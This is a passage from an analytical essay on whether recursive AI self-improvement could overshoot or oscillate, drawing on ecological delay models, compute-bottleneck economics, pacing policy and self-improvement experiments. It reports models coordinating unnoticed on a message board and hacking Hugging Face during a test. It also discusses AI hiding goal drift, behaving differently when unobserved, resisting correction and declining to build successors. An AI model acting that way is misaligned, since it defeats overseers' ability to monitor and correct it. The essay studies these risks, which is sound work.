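Wolfram Cloud's *Section 2.5*, part of a set of course notes, makes the same argument with a point moving along a line. The point can't pass a position moving right and later pass it moving left. So capability that starts below its ceiling can approach the ceiling but cannot rise above it and come back, even once.

The argument assumes that the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability. Ord notes that a curve can dip if the speed also depends on the date. For example, investment might rise and fall with the wider economy, causing AI capability to do the same. These swings would come from outside the self-improvement loop. For the loop to generate its own oscillation, capability must be able to grow from a given level at one time and decline from that same level at another. This can happen if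 the restraint responds late, if progress comes in separate steps, or if a second quantity changes along with capability.

The standard models of all three come from ecology. They offer a way to work out which combinations of growth and restraint could make AI capability oscillate, but nobody has fitted them to AI data.

### A restraint that arrives late

The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson added a delay to the logistic equation in *Circular Causal Systems in Ecology* (1948). Hutchinson's example, as Ruan explains it, was *Daphnia*, the water flea. The number of eggs depends on how much food there is while the eggs are forming. By the time they hatch, other newly hatched animals may have used up the room for more. In the notation used here, the equation is

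dA/dt = gA(t)(1 − A(t−τ)/K)

where A(t) is capability now and A(t−τ) is what it was τ ago. A rule that regulators wrote in response to last year's AI systems would be this kind of restraint.

When capability reaches K, the restraint still corresponds to the lower level of a time τ earlier, so growth continues. It stops a time τ later, when the bracket reaches zero. By then capability is above K, and it starts to fall. It passes K again on the way down and keeps falling for another τ, because the restraint still corresponds to an earlier, higher level.

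Whether these swings happen at all, and whether they die out, depends on the product gτ. To see why, let x be a small gap between capability and K. The equation is then very nearly

dx/dt = −gx(t−τ)

Substituting a smoothly closing gap, x = e^(−st), into the equation gives g = se^(−sτ). The right-hand side is largest when s = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ), so the gap can close smoothly only if gτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.368.

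A swing of constant size, x = cos(ωt), has slope −ω sin(ωt), which must equal −g cos(ωt − ωτ). The two match if the delay is a quarter of a cycle (ωτ = π/2) and ω = g, so gτ = π/2, or about 1.571, and a full cycle lasts 4τ. When gτ is between 0.368 and 1.571, capability overshoots and the swings die out. Above 1.571, they continue forever.

This calculation holds only for small gaps. The mathematician E. M. Wright proved in 1955 that capability (a population, in the original setting) settles from any positive starting level if gτ is below 1.5, and conjectured that the same is true up to π/2. Ruan still listed this as an open problem. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) has since proved the conjecture, and *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025) gives the result for the whole range, including π/2.

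The delay is easier to understand when measured in doubling times, where one doubling time is how long capability would take to double with no restraint. Capability overshoots if the delay is longer than about half a doubling time, and the swings become permanent if it is longer than about 2.3 doubling times. If g is 0.5 a year, these thresholds are about nine months and just over three years. If g is 2 a year, they are a little over two months and a little over nine months. A restraint that takes effect a year late would therefore cause only a small overshoot at the slower growth rate, but endless swings at the faster one.

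The swings grow quickly as gτ increases. At gτ = 1, capability that starts far below K overshoots it by about 27% and then settles. At gτ = 2, capability in the numerical solution cycles permanently between about 2.9K and 0.07K, and each cycle lasts about 4.4 times the delay.

A restraint that acts immediately can prevent lasting oscillation. Ruan considers a population with two restraints, one immediate and one delayed. If the immediate restraint is at least as strong as the delayed one, the population settles however long the delay is. A weaker immediate restraint still helps. One that supplies a third of the total, for instance, raises the threshold for permanent swings from gτ = 1.57 to about 3.6. So a slow restraint on AI, such as legislation, would not cause lasting oscillation if something faster, such as a shortage of computing power, already supplied at least half of the total restraint.

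Hutchinson's equation has a mixed record even in ecology. The entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept sheep blowflies in a laboratory for nearly two years and recorded population cycles of 35 to 40 days. The equation reproduces these cycles only if the delay is about nine days, but the real delay is the time a larva takes to become an adult, which is about 15 days. A later model with a separate death rate for adults gave the correct delay. A good fit to a cycle is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism.

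Whether a delay causes oscillation also depends on where it appears in the equation. *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) derives a delayed logistic equation from the behaviour of dividing cells and discusses another derived earlier by other researchers. Neither equation produces the sustained cycles of Hutchinson's version. A delayed restraint can therefore lead to oscillation, but even a long delay does not guarantee it.

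### Progress in separate steps

AI developers release models one at a time, and a restraint may only take effect between one generation and the next. The ecologist Robert May studied the equivalent problem in insects that breed once a year. In the notation used here, the simplest equation in May (1975), in *Biological Populations Obeying Difference Equations*, is

next A = A + gA(1 − A/K)

Here g is growth per generation instead of per year. At g = 2, capability far below the ceiling triples in each generation.

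Near the ceiling, each generation multiplies the gap between A and K by roughly 1 − g. If g is 0.5, the gap halves every time and capability approaches K smoothly. If g is 1.5, the gap also halves but changes sign, so capability alternates above and below K as it settles. If g is more than 2, the gap changes sign and grows each generation.

At g = 2.3, capability ends up alternating between two levels, 0.69K and 1.18K. Starting from 0.69K, the equation adds 2.3 × 0.69K × 0.31, or about 0.49K, which takes capability to 1.18K. The next step subtracts the same amount and returns capability to 0.69K. Each step overshoots K, so the alternation continues.

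When g rises above 2.449, capability cycles through four levels. Above 2.544 it cycles through eight, then 16 and so on as g increases. At 2.570 capability becomes chaotic, which means it stays within bounds but may never repeat itself.

| Behaviour | Delayed logistic: value of gτ | Step-by-step logistic: value of g |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth approach to K | Up to 0.368 | Up to 1 |
| Overshoot, then settling | 0.368 to 1.571 | 1 to 2 |
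| Permanent regular cycles | Above 1.571 | 2 to 2.570 |
| Chaos | – | 2.570 to 3, with narrow bands of regular cycles |

Chaos matters for forecasting because the equation contains no randomness. At g = 3, a small error in the starting value doubles, on average, with each generation, so an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the swings after about 20 generations. *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (May, 1976) concludes that long-term prediction is impossible in such cases, even if the model is simple and every parameter is known exactly. Irregular ups and downs also don't prove that something outside the system is disturbing it.

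The exact numbers in the table apply only to this formula. The formula is also flawed, because it makes a population far enough above K negative in the next generation. May's preferred alternative avoids this and goes through the same sequence, with cycles starting at g = 2 and chaos at 2.692. At g = 3.3, its swings can take a population from three times K to less than half a per cent of K. Both formulas have a hump, meaning that beyond a certain point, a higher level in one generation leads to a lower level in the next. May also gives a formula without the hump, and it always settles smoothly, however fast the growth. Separate steps are therefore not enough to cause oscillation. More capability in one generation would also have to lead to less in the next, and it is far from clear that AI capability can fall at all.

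Real populations mostly do not oscillate in this way. When researchers fitted a related equation to 24 natural insect populations and four laboratory ones, most of the natural populations fell in the stable region, while the laboratory ones tended towards cycles or chaos. May suggests that the laboratory insects lacked many of the causes of death that keep wild populations in check. He also warns that no species lives alone, and that reducing everything around it to a couple of fixed numbers "may do great violence to the reality". This objection applies even more strongly to a single equation for AI capability.

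### Using up a resource

A restraint can also be late because growth depends on a stock that takes time to run down. Suppose that AI capability depends on a resource R, which could be anything that AI development uses up and that renews slowly. Measure R so that capability is constant when R = 1, and let the stock refill to 2 when nothing is using it. A simple version is

dA/dt = gA(R − 1)

dR/dt = ½sR(2 − R − A/K)

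The renewal rate s sets how quickly the resource recovers, and K is now the level of capability that the resource can support permanently. Ecologists use similar equations for predators and prey. Here, capability corresponds to the predator and the resource to the prey.

The model has no explicit delay, but capability can still overshoot. When capability rises past K, the stock is still well above 1, so growth continues until the stock has run down. Capability then falls until the stock recovers. The proof against oscillation doesn't apply to this model because R differs each time capability passes the same level, so capability can rise through that level and later fall through it.

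The overshoot is larger when the resource renews slowly compared with how fast capability grows. In one example, g is 1 a year, capability starts low and the stock starts full. If s is 1, capability peaks at about 1.4K and soon settles. If s is 0.1, renewal is ten times slower and capability reaches almost 7K. It then collapses, and is at a twentieth of K about 17 years after the peak. Close to the balance point, capability doesn't oscillate if s is more than eight times g.

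The swings in this model always die out. They can become permanent if the model also limits how fast each predator can eat, which here means how fast AI development can use the resource. The ecologist Michael Rosenzweig pointed out in 1971 that in models of this kind, a richer food supply can destabilise a previously steady population. Supplying more of a scarce resource could therefore make AI progress less steady as well as faster.

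If the resource does not renew, capability rises only once. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera in which population and technology grow together while using up non-renewable resources. If the resources run out first, population levels off and then probably declines. Sandberg also describes a model of cities in which growth heads toward a singularity but reverses when resources run short, unless an innovation resets the limits in time. Each reset allows another burst of growth, but the next crisis comes sooner, so innovations have to arrive faster and faster.

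Replacing a resource like this with a simple delay is risky. Hutchinson's equation includes a time lag but no food supply. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) compares it with models of a chemostat, a tank in which microbes live on a steady supply of nutrients. Hutchinson's equation behaves in a considerably more complicated way than the logistic equation derived by modeling the nutrients. Some of its oscillations may therefore come from replacing the food supply with a delay rather than from a food shortage. May notes that chaos requires at least three continuously changing quantities, so a model with only two cannot produce it.

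### Fast growth and slow restraint

Despite these differences, overshoot becomes more likely in all three models when growth is fast compared with the restraint. The relevant measure is g relative to the delay in Hutchinson's equation, growth in one generation in May's, and g relative to the renewal rate in the resource model. May calls it a general engineering precept that "excessively long time delays in otherwise stabilizing feedback mechanisms" lead to lasting cycles.

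The precept has an awkward consequence for an intelligence explosion, because the growth rate g would not stay constant. Suppose that capability follows the power law kA^p with a delayed restraint:

dA/dt = kA(t)^p (1 − A(t−τ)/K)

Near the ceiling, this behaves like Hutchinson's equation with g replaced by kK^(p−1). If p is 1, the height of the ceiling makes no difference, and with k = 0.5 a year, capability close to K settles as long as the restraint is less than about three years late. With the same k and p = 1.5, the restraint must be less than four months late if the ceiling is 100 times the starting level, and less than about 11 days late if it is 10,000 times. The stronger the self-improvement and the higher the ceiling, the faster the restraint has to be. A restraint that works smoothly in the early stages could therefore cause a large overshoot later, even if its delay stays the same.

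A delay in the amplifying part of the loop, by contrast, slows growth, as in Burtsev's model, but doesn't make capability oscillate. If better AI speeds up research only after a time τ, the help arrives late but still pushes in the same direction. In the equation dA/dt = gA(t−τ) with g = 1 a year, a one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from about eight months to about 15, but growth is still exponential. Slow development cycles therefore don't cause oscillation by themselves, and they may make it less likely, because slower growth gives a late restraint more time to take effect.

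## What could hold self-improvement back in practice?

For capability to oscillate, something must oppose its rise more strongly as it climbs, act after a delay, and eventually push it down. In the ecological models, deaths provide the downward push. AI has no obvious equivalent. The questions to ask about any possible restraint are therefore whether it strengthens as capability rises, how long it takes to act, and whether it lowers capability or only slows its growth.

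### Computing power for experiments

AI research relies on experiments, which need computing power, or compute. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but nobody installed more chips, most of them might end up waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as the best objection to an explosion driven by better algorithms alone, then tries to answer it.

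The precise version of the objection borrows a formula that economists use for production in general:

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, C is compute, and L is research labour from people or AI, with all three equal to 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and Forethought puts it at a half. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with compute fixed at today's level, the speed cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). The table gives the speed for different amounts of labour at that level of compute.

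| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI raised the objection using an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency rose tenfold. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed between about 2 and 100 times today's.

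Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and fast AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

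Forethought also argues that the real bottleneck is the number of experiments, which can rise without more chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that a laboratory can never run many of those. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving. This answer is good but not decisive, because the number of researchers also grew quickly over that decade, and their extra work could have made up for the shortage of large experiments.

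Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so that compute would not hold back the early stages of an explosion. The table supports this for a tenfold increase in labour, where the choice of ρ hardly matters. By a thousandfold increase, ρ = −0.2 already makes progress three times slower than ρ = 0. Forethought puts the chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year at 10–40%, with compute bottlenecks included. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.)

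A shortage of compute also gives a company a strong incentive to buy more chips when AI makes its researchers more productive. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and compute makes it four times as fast.

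Whatever the value of ρ, this model caps only the speed of progress, so capability keeps rising. Most people would call progress at 32 times today's speed an explosion. Even if the maximum were only twice today's speed, a shortage of chips would not make existing algorithms worse.

### Chips, power and money

Companies can add compute, but more slowly than they can change software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip design and chip production, each with a longer time lag than the last. If a shortage of compute stopped the software loop, the hardware loops could restart it later. Forethought also estimates that software improvements alone could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

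Money is a nearer limit. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects investors to fund one round of data centres, see what the resulting products earn, and only then decide on the next. Larger projects also take longer to go from a decision to a product. Both effects strengthen with scale, so this is a fairly pure case of closed-loop restraint. The feedback is also slow, because investors learn whether they have built too much only after they have built it, and this kind of delay causes booms and busts in other markets.

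Electricity also limits self-improvement, at least in theory. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives a maximum rate of improvement from a site's power supply. It uses Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt site could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. Today's chips use vastly more energy per operation than this minimum, so grid connections and cooling will limit a site long before Landauer's principle does. Converting this erasure rate into a limit on AI progress also requires knowing how much capability each erased bit can add, which nobody has measured.

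### Incidents, laws and deliberate pauses

People may restrain AI in response to what they see it do, but this takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

Events in 2026 give some idea of the delay. OpenAI trained models for months while the models shared what was in effect a message board. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the world lacked tools for slowing automated AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. By the end of November, about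 four months after that request, Amodei was offering an "early outline" of possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

This restraint may not strengthen as AI improves. More capable systems can cause worse incidents and more alarm, but they also earn more money and put those who fall behind at a greater disadvantage. The employees' statement says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

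Anthropic still slowed down slightly on its own, delaying the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that it is very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei proposes legislation that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

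The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much delay such measures would cause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's figures for the pretraining delay and the waiting periods, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the estimate for a cap on compute. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the waiting periods through the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

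| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
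| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| | Superintelligence (60-day wait) | 126 days |
| 15% cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

All these figures come from one group or its model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland says the estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait is highly uncertain, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. But there is a convincing explanation for why the numbers are small. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the six-week pretraining delay, so the postponed run can start from a better recipe. Gould and Bostock point out that researchers also keep working during a waiting period, using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

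The cap has a larger effect because it reduces the research itself. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research. A 15% cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. By the formula Tadepalli uses, this would roughly halve the speed of software progress, even before counting the loss of AI researchers that run on the same chips.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's promise of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If dangerous AI is six generations of Anthropic's models away, as Häggström supposes, six such waits would delay it by at most 84 days.

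Amodei calls the 14-day waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Reactor operators push control rods further in when the reaction runs too fast, but the waiting period has a fixed length. It still slows faster development proportionally more, adding about 8% to a six-month generation and nearly half to a one-month generation. If nobody evaded it, it would set a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes, which rules out a finite-time singularity but not a runaway in the ordinary sense.

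Other proposals would tighten restrictions as capability rises. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends dynamic limits on research compute and a deployment tax that depends on capability, because an early pause could use up time that would be worth more later. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes a pause from "pacing", which means going faster when security and institutions are keeping up and slower when they aren't, but adds that nobody yet knows how to implement pacing.

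A single company or country can slow itself without slowing the frontier much, because its rivals continue. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also slow China's, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

None of these proposals aims to reverse progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that preceded the delay, describes the purpose as giving risk prevention time to keep up, and says "Progress will still seem fast".

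### Would an AI build its own replacement?

AI systems might also hold themselves back. The philosopher David Chalmers listed disinclination among the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion, since a system that can build a better successor may not want to. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI with its own goals has reason to fear a more capable successor, because a successor with different goals could override them. People fear superintelligent AI for the same reason. If the AI can't make sure that the successor shares its goals, it may do better not to build one.

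Even checking whether a successor performs better is hard. If a new chess program wins 50.5% of its games against the old one, with no draws, it takes about 40,000 games to tell the improvement from luck with reasonable confidence. If it wins 55%, about 400 games are enough. Showing that failures are rare can take even more tests. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million attempts, a tester needs about three million attempts without a failure. Goals are harder to test than chess, because a system might behave differently when it detects that nobody is checking.

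This restraint could act without delay, since an AI that foresees the danger can stop before any harm occurs. It might also grow stronger as AI becomes more capable, because a smarter system would understand the danger better. But a smarter system would also be better at working out how to verify a successor's goals, and once it could do so, its reason for holding back would disappear, possibly suddenly.

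A more serious difficulty is that the AI may not be the one deciding. An AI company chooses which models to train, and if one model refused to help, the company could use another or train the refusal away. The argument also assumes that the AI has lasting goals and puts them above its instructions. A system that only does the research it is told to do would not refuse to build its successor.

Even an AI with goals of its own might accept the risk of building a successor. It might be too weak to achieve its goals otherwise, expect people to shut it down, or know that a rival was about to build something stronger. It could also choose safer improvements, such as faster code, more chips or more copies of itself, and avoid only a radical redesign. This reluctance would probably affect how AI systems improve more than whether they do, and it would not reduce the capabilities they already have.

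### Caps, gates and feedback control

Engineers could also limit self-improvement deliberately. Jafari and colleagues propose a controller that regularly monitors a data centre's power use, temperature, data traffic and benchmark results. It can then lower the power cap, throttle jobs or close an evaluation gate, which blocks further development until the system passes a test.

Jafari and colleagues prove that the controller keeps progress slow enough to rule out a finite-time singularity, which is the reverse of Ord's condition for blow-up. This is a weak form of safety, because capability could still double every week. They add that capability is bounded if the permitted speed has a fixed maximum, but this is true only in the sense that capability is finite at any given date. Capability that grows by a steady ten points a year still passes every level eventually.

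A constant power cap may not prevent a singularity. In their model, the speed of progress is the product of two factors, one that depends on capability and one that depends on resources, and the cap limits only the resources. Suppose that dA/dt = cA², where c is proportional to power, and that capability starts at 1. Halving the power doubles the time to the singularity but doesn't remove it. To turn the growth into an ordinary exponential, the controller would have to cut power in proportion to 1/A. When capability had risen a hundredfold, the site would be running on 1% of its original power. A cap that strong would be closed-loop restraint in the full sense, and the site's owner would have strong reason to resist it.

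The controller also depends on timely measurements. Jafari and colleagues leave delays to future work, although delay can make an otherwise steadying restraint overshoot. OpenAI's models used their message board unnoticed for months, which suggests that the delay in practice could be long.

Developers could also use feedback to correct an AI's goals. Much early work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, assumed that developers had to get the goals exactly right before self-improvement began, because any error might grow with each generation. Some researchers reply that a spacecraft reaches Mars because its controllers measure its drift and correct its course, not because its launch was perfect. Developers could similarly test each generation of AI for drift in its goals, and correct any drift before that generation helped to build the next.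 They could also pause the AI while they did this to reduce the feedback delay, which isn't possible with a spacecraft in flight.

The comparison with steering a spacecraft is weakest on defining the target and measuring the error, which are strengths of control engineering. A navigator knows where Mars is and can measure the distance to it, but nobody can precisely define the right goals for an AI or reliably measure how far a model is from them. If developers correct a model using a flawed test, they may teach it to pass the test without bringing it closer to those goals. Unlike a spacecraft, a capable enough system might also hide its drift or resist correction.

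Even if it worked, this kind of control would regulate goals, not capability. Pauses for testing would slow growth by lengthening each generation. But reliable tests would also weaken other restraints. Governments would have less reason to intervene, and an AI that could check its successor's goals would have less reason to hesitate to build it.

### Why most restraints produce a staircase

The table compares the restraints on the three questions. Its entries are judgements, and the delays are rough.

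| Restraint | Stronger as capability rises? | Delay | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Yes, if research labour grows faster than chips | Little | Slows growth |
| Investment and lead times | Yes, with the scale of spending | Years | Slows growth; hardware may shrink |
| Incidents and laws | Uncertain | Months to years | Slows growth; may withdraw models |
| Fixed waiting periods | Only relative to shorter generations | None once in force | Slows growth |
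| Reluctance to build successors | Perhaps, until AI can verify their goals | None | Slows or stops growth |
| Adjustable caps and gates | By design | Time needed to measure and respond | Slows or stops growth |

Nearly all of them act on the speed of progress. In an equation, they multiply that speed by a factor u between 0 and 1:

dA/dt = u f(A)

Here f(A) is the speed without any restraint. As long as f(A) is positive, capability cannot fall, however much u varies. This fits AI, because knowledge, code and a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) do not wear out.

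Suppose that capability doubles in six months, stops for six months, doubles again, and so on. Starting from 1, it reaches 2 after six months, 4 after two years and 32 after five, against 1,024 after five years with no pauses. The *growth rate* oscillates, but capability rises in steps and never falls. If the threshold for superintelligence is 20, the pauses move the crossing from about 2.2 years to about 4.2, but they don't bring capability back below the threshold afterwards. The estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that real pauses would delay the crossing by less than this, unless they stopped the research as well as the training.

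In Hutchinson's equation at gτ = 1, the restraint acts late and capability overshoots the ceiling by 27%. It falls back only because the restraint makes growth negative above the ceiling. If the restraint can only stop growth, capability still overshoots by 27% but then stays there, as the temperature would in a perfectly insulated house.

So for AI, late restraint is more likely to result in a permanent overshoot than in oscillation. That is worse for a society that hopes to correct its mistakes afterwards, because a regulator who reacts too late can prevent the next advance but does not automatically undo the last one.

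### How capability could fall

The simplest way to lower capability is to withdraw a model. This immediately lowers the capability in use, but the weights still exist and the company can switch the model back on. A company can't withdraw weights it has published, because other people have copies.

Some proposals for slowing AI would withdraw part of the capability available for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers a rule that developers may use only models at least some number of months old for AI research. Suppose a three-month lag takes effect all at once, when capability is doubling every six months. On the first day, the best model available for research would be 29% less capable than the one it replaced. Available capability would return to its old level three months later and keep rising. The fall would recur only if a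 regulator kept lengthening and shortening the lag.

Developers can also remove an ability through training, for instance by leaving material on hacking out of the training data. The successor may be worse at hacking while it improves at everything else. Doing the same to the abilities that drive self-improvement would harm the product much more, because AI research relies on the same programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for. If a successor turns out worse by accident, as can happen when models train on their own output, the company can keep the old one.

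Chips fail and become obsolete, and war or export controls can cut off access to them. Losing chips reduces the number of AI copies that can run, and therefore the total work that AI can do. Capability can fall in that sense even though the best model remains as intelligent as before.

The number of working chips would have to fall quickly to outpace better software. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for a sudden loss of half of all chips in under eight months, if research continued at its old speed. If companies stopped buying chips and a fifth of the existing ones went out of service each year, the total work that AI could do would still grow about 2.4-fold a year. Two-thirds of the chips would have to disappear every year to keep that total from rising. These figures overstate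 how well AI progress would hold up, because research would slow down with fewer chips, but ordinary wear and a single collapse in investment still seem unlikely to offset the gains from software.

A cycle of boom and bust is the most plausible route to real oscillation, though it would affect the amount of AI work more than the ability of the best model. It would also require software progress to have already slowed a great deal. Deliberately destroying both the chips and every copy of the weights could lower capability much further, but that would be a collapse rather than an oscillation unless people rebuilt the systems and then destroyed them again.

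## What have self-improving programs done in experiments?

The restraints on AI companies mostly slow progress without reversing it. Small self-improving programs have been less predictable in experiments. Some kept improving until nearly the end of the run, some levelled off after a few rounds, some got worse, and some repeated the same cycle.

The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues is the best guide to these results. About 74% of its 1,250 papers date from 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. Its main conclusion is that the success of a loop depends on what judges the improvements. From most to least reliable, the judges are:

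1. Formal verifiers, such as a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A sound one never accepts a false result.
2. Tests that run the code. These are reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.
3. Learned judges, such as an AI model that grades answers. They make mistakes, and the model they grade can learn to exploit those mistakes.
4. The model's own confidence, or the agreement among its answers. These signals are the cheapest and the easiest to fool.

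Chen and colleagues call this a pattern they noticed, not a measured law. Most of the experiments below fit it, but not all.

### Revising and grading their own work

In the simplest loop, a language model criticises its own answer and then tries to improve it. Madaan and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as Self-Refine. Zhang and colleagues point out in their review of the field that its gains stop after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues (2024) showed that models without outside feedback mostly could not correct their own reasoning, and revision often made their answers worse.

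*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), which the survey describes, ran the process for ten rounds with models from three companies on four kinds of task. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but rose again after a single outside check in the third round. The experiment measured how much the answers changed, not how good they were, and a model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it. But the effect of the outside check suggests that the models had got stuck before they finished.

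Revision may improve a text without fixing what was wrong with it. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on literary translation in seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while gains in preserving the original meaning were smaller and less consistent. Newer methods therefore usually run the code, look up the facts or call a solver, and give the result back to the model, rather than relying on self-criticism alone.

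Revising answers does not improve the model itself, but developers can make the gains last by training a model on its own best work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the model wrote answers, graded them and learned from the grades. The trained model did both jobs in the next round and improved at both each time. This was an early working example of a recursive training loop, but its judge came from the bottom half of the list. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of self-grading rewards confident mistakes too much, so training reinforces them.

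### Learning from their own output

The best-known example of decline is model collapse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained successive models on the output of earlier ones. The models first lost the rare cases in the original data and then degenerated.

A toy example shows why. Suppose a model generates 100 examples, and the next model learns only the frequencies in those 100. Something that makes up 1% of the original data has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, it cannot come back, because no later model sees it. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) give the average rate of loss. If each generation learns from N examples, the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ falls by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 100 examples, this chance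 halves about every 69 generations, and with 10,000, about every 6,900.

This calculation assumes that each model's output replaces the earlier data. Later studies added the output to the original data instead, which can prevent the decline. Zenil and colleagues explain that the two sets of results are compatible because they come from different procedures. Real developers can keep their old data, so the collapse of a sealed loop is weak evidence that AI progress will reverse. But Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping.

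In the simplest model of a self-improvement loop, each generation mixes a share α of correct outside data with its own output, which leaves 1 − α of the previous error. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 generations, although by then outside data make up just 1% of the mix. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The loop can therefore remove its error even if the outside share shrinks to zero, as long as the sum of the shares over all generations grows without limit. This ignores sampling noise, which the loop can overcome only with larger and larger samples. The survey attributes a stronger claim to Zenil, that a loop must degenerate if the outside share shrinks to zero, and the newer paper corrects it. Nobody has measured how little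 outside data is enough for real language models.

Outside data also does not prevent every decline. In *Self-improvement can self-regress* (2026), Jianzhe Lin trained models to write code and rewarded them for verifiably correct results. The success rate on first attempts rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard techniques for stopping a model from drifting too far did not prevent the collapse. This is the main exception to the survey's pattern, because the models declined even though the test was reliable. A reliable test can identify a better model without ensuring that training produces one. The success rate also rose and fell only once, rather than oscillating.

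### Rewriting their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so later programs test each rewrite instead. They usually edit the harness, the code that gives a language model its tools, instructions and memory, and leave the model itself unchanged.

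An early example was STOP (Zelikman and colleagues, 2024), a program for improving other programs that also received its own code as input. *Dalek* (2026) reports that STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. This resembles von Neumann's critical size, below which each machine builds one worse than itself.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, described a coding agent that works on itself over many rounds:

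1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code.
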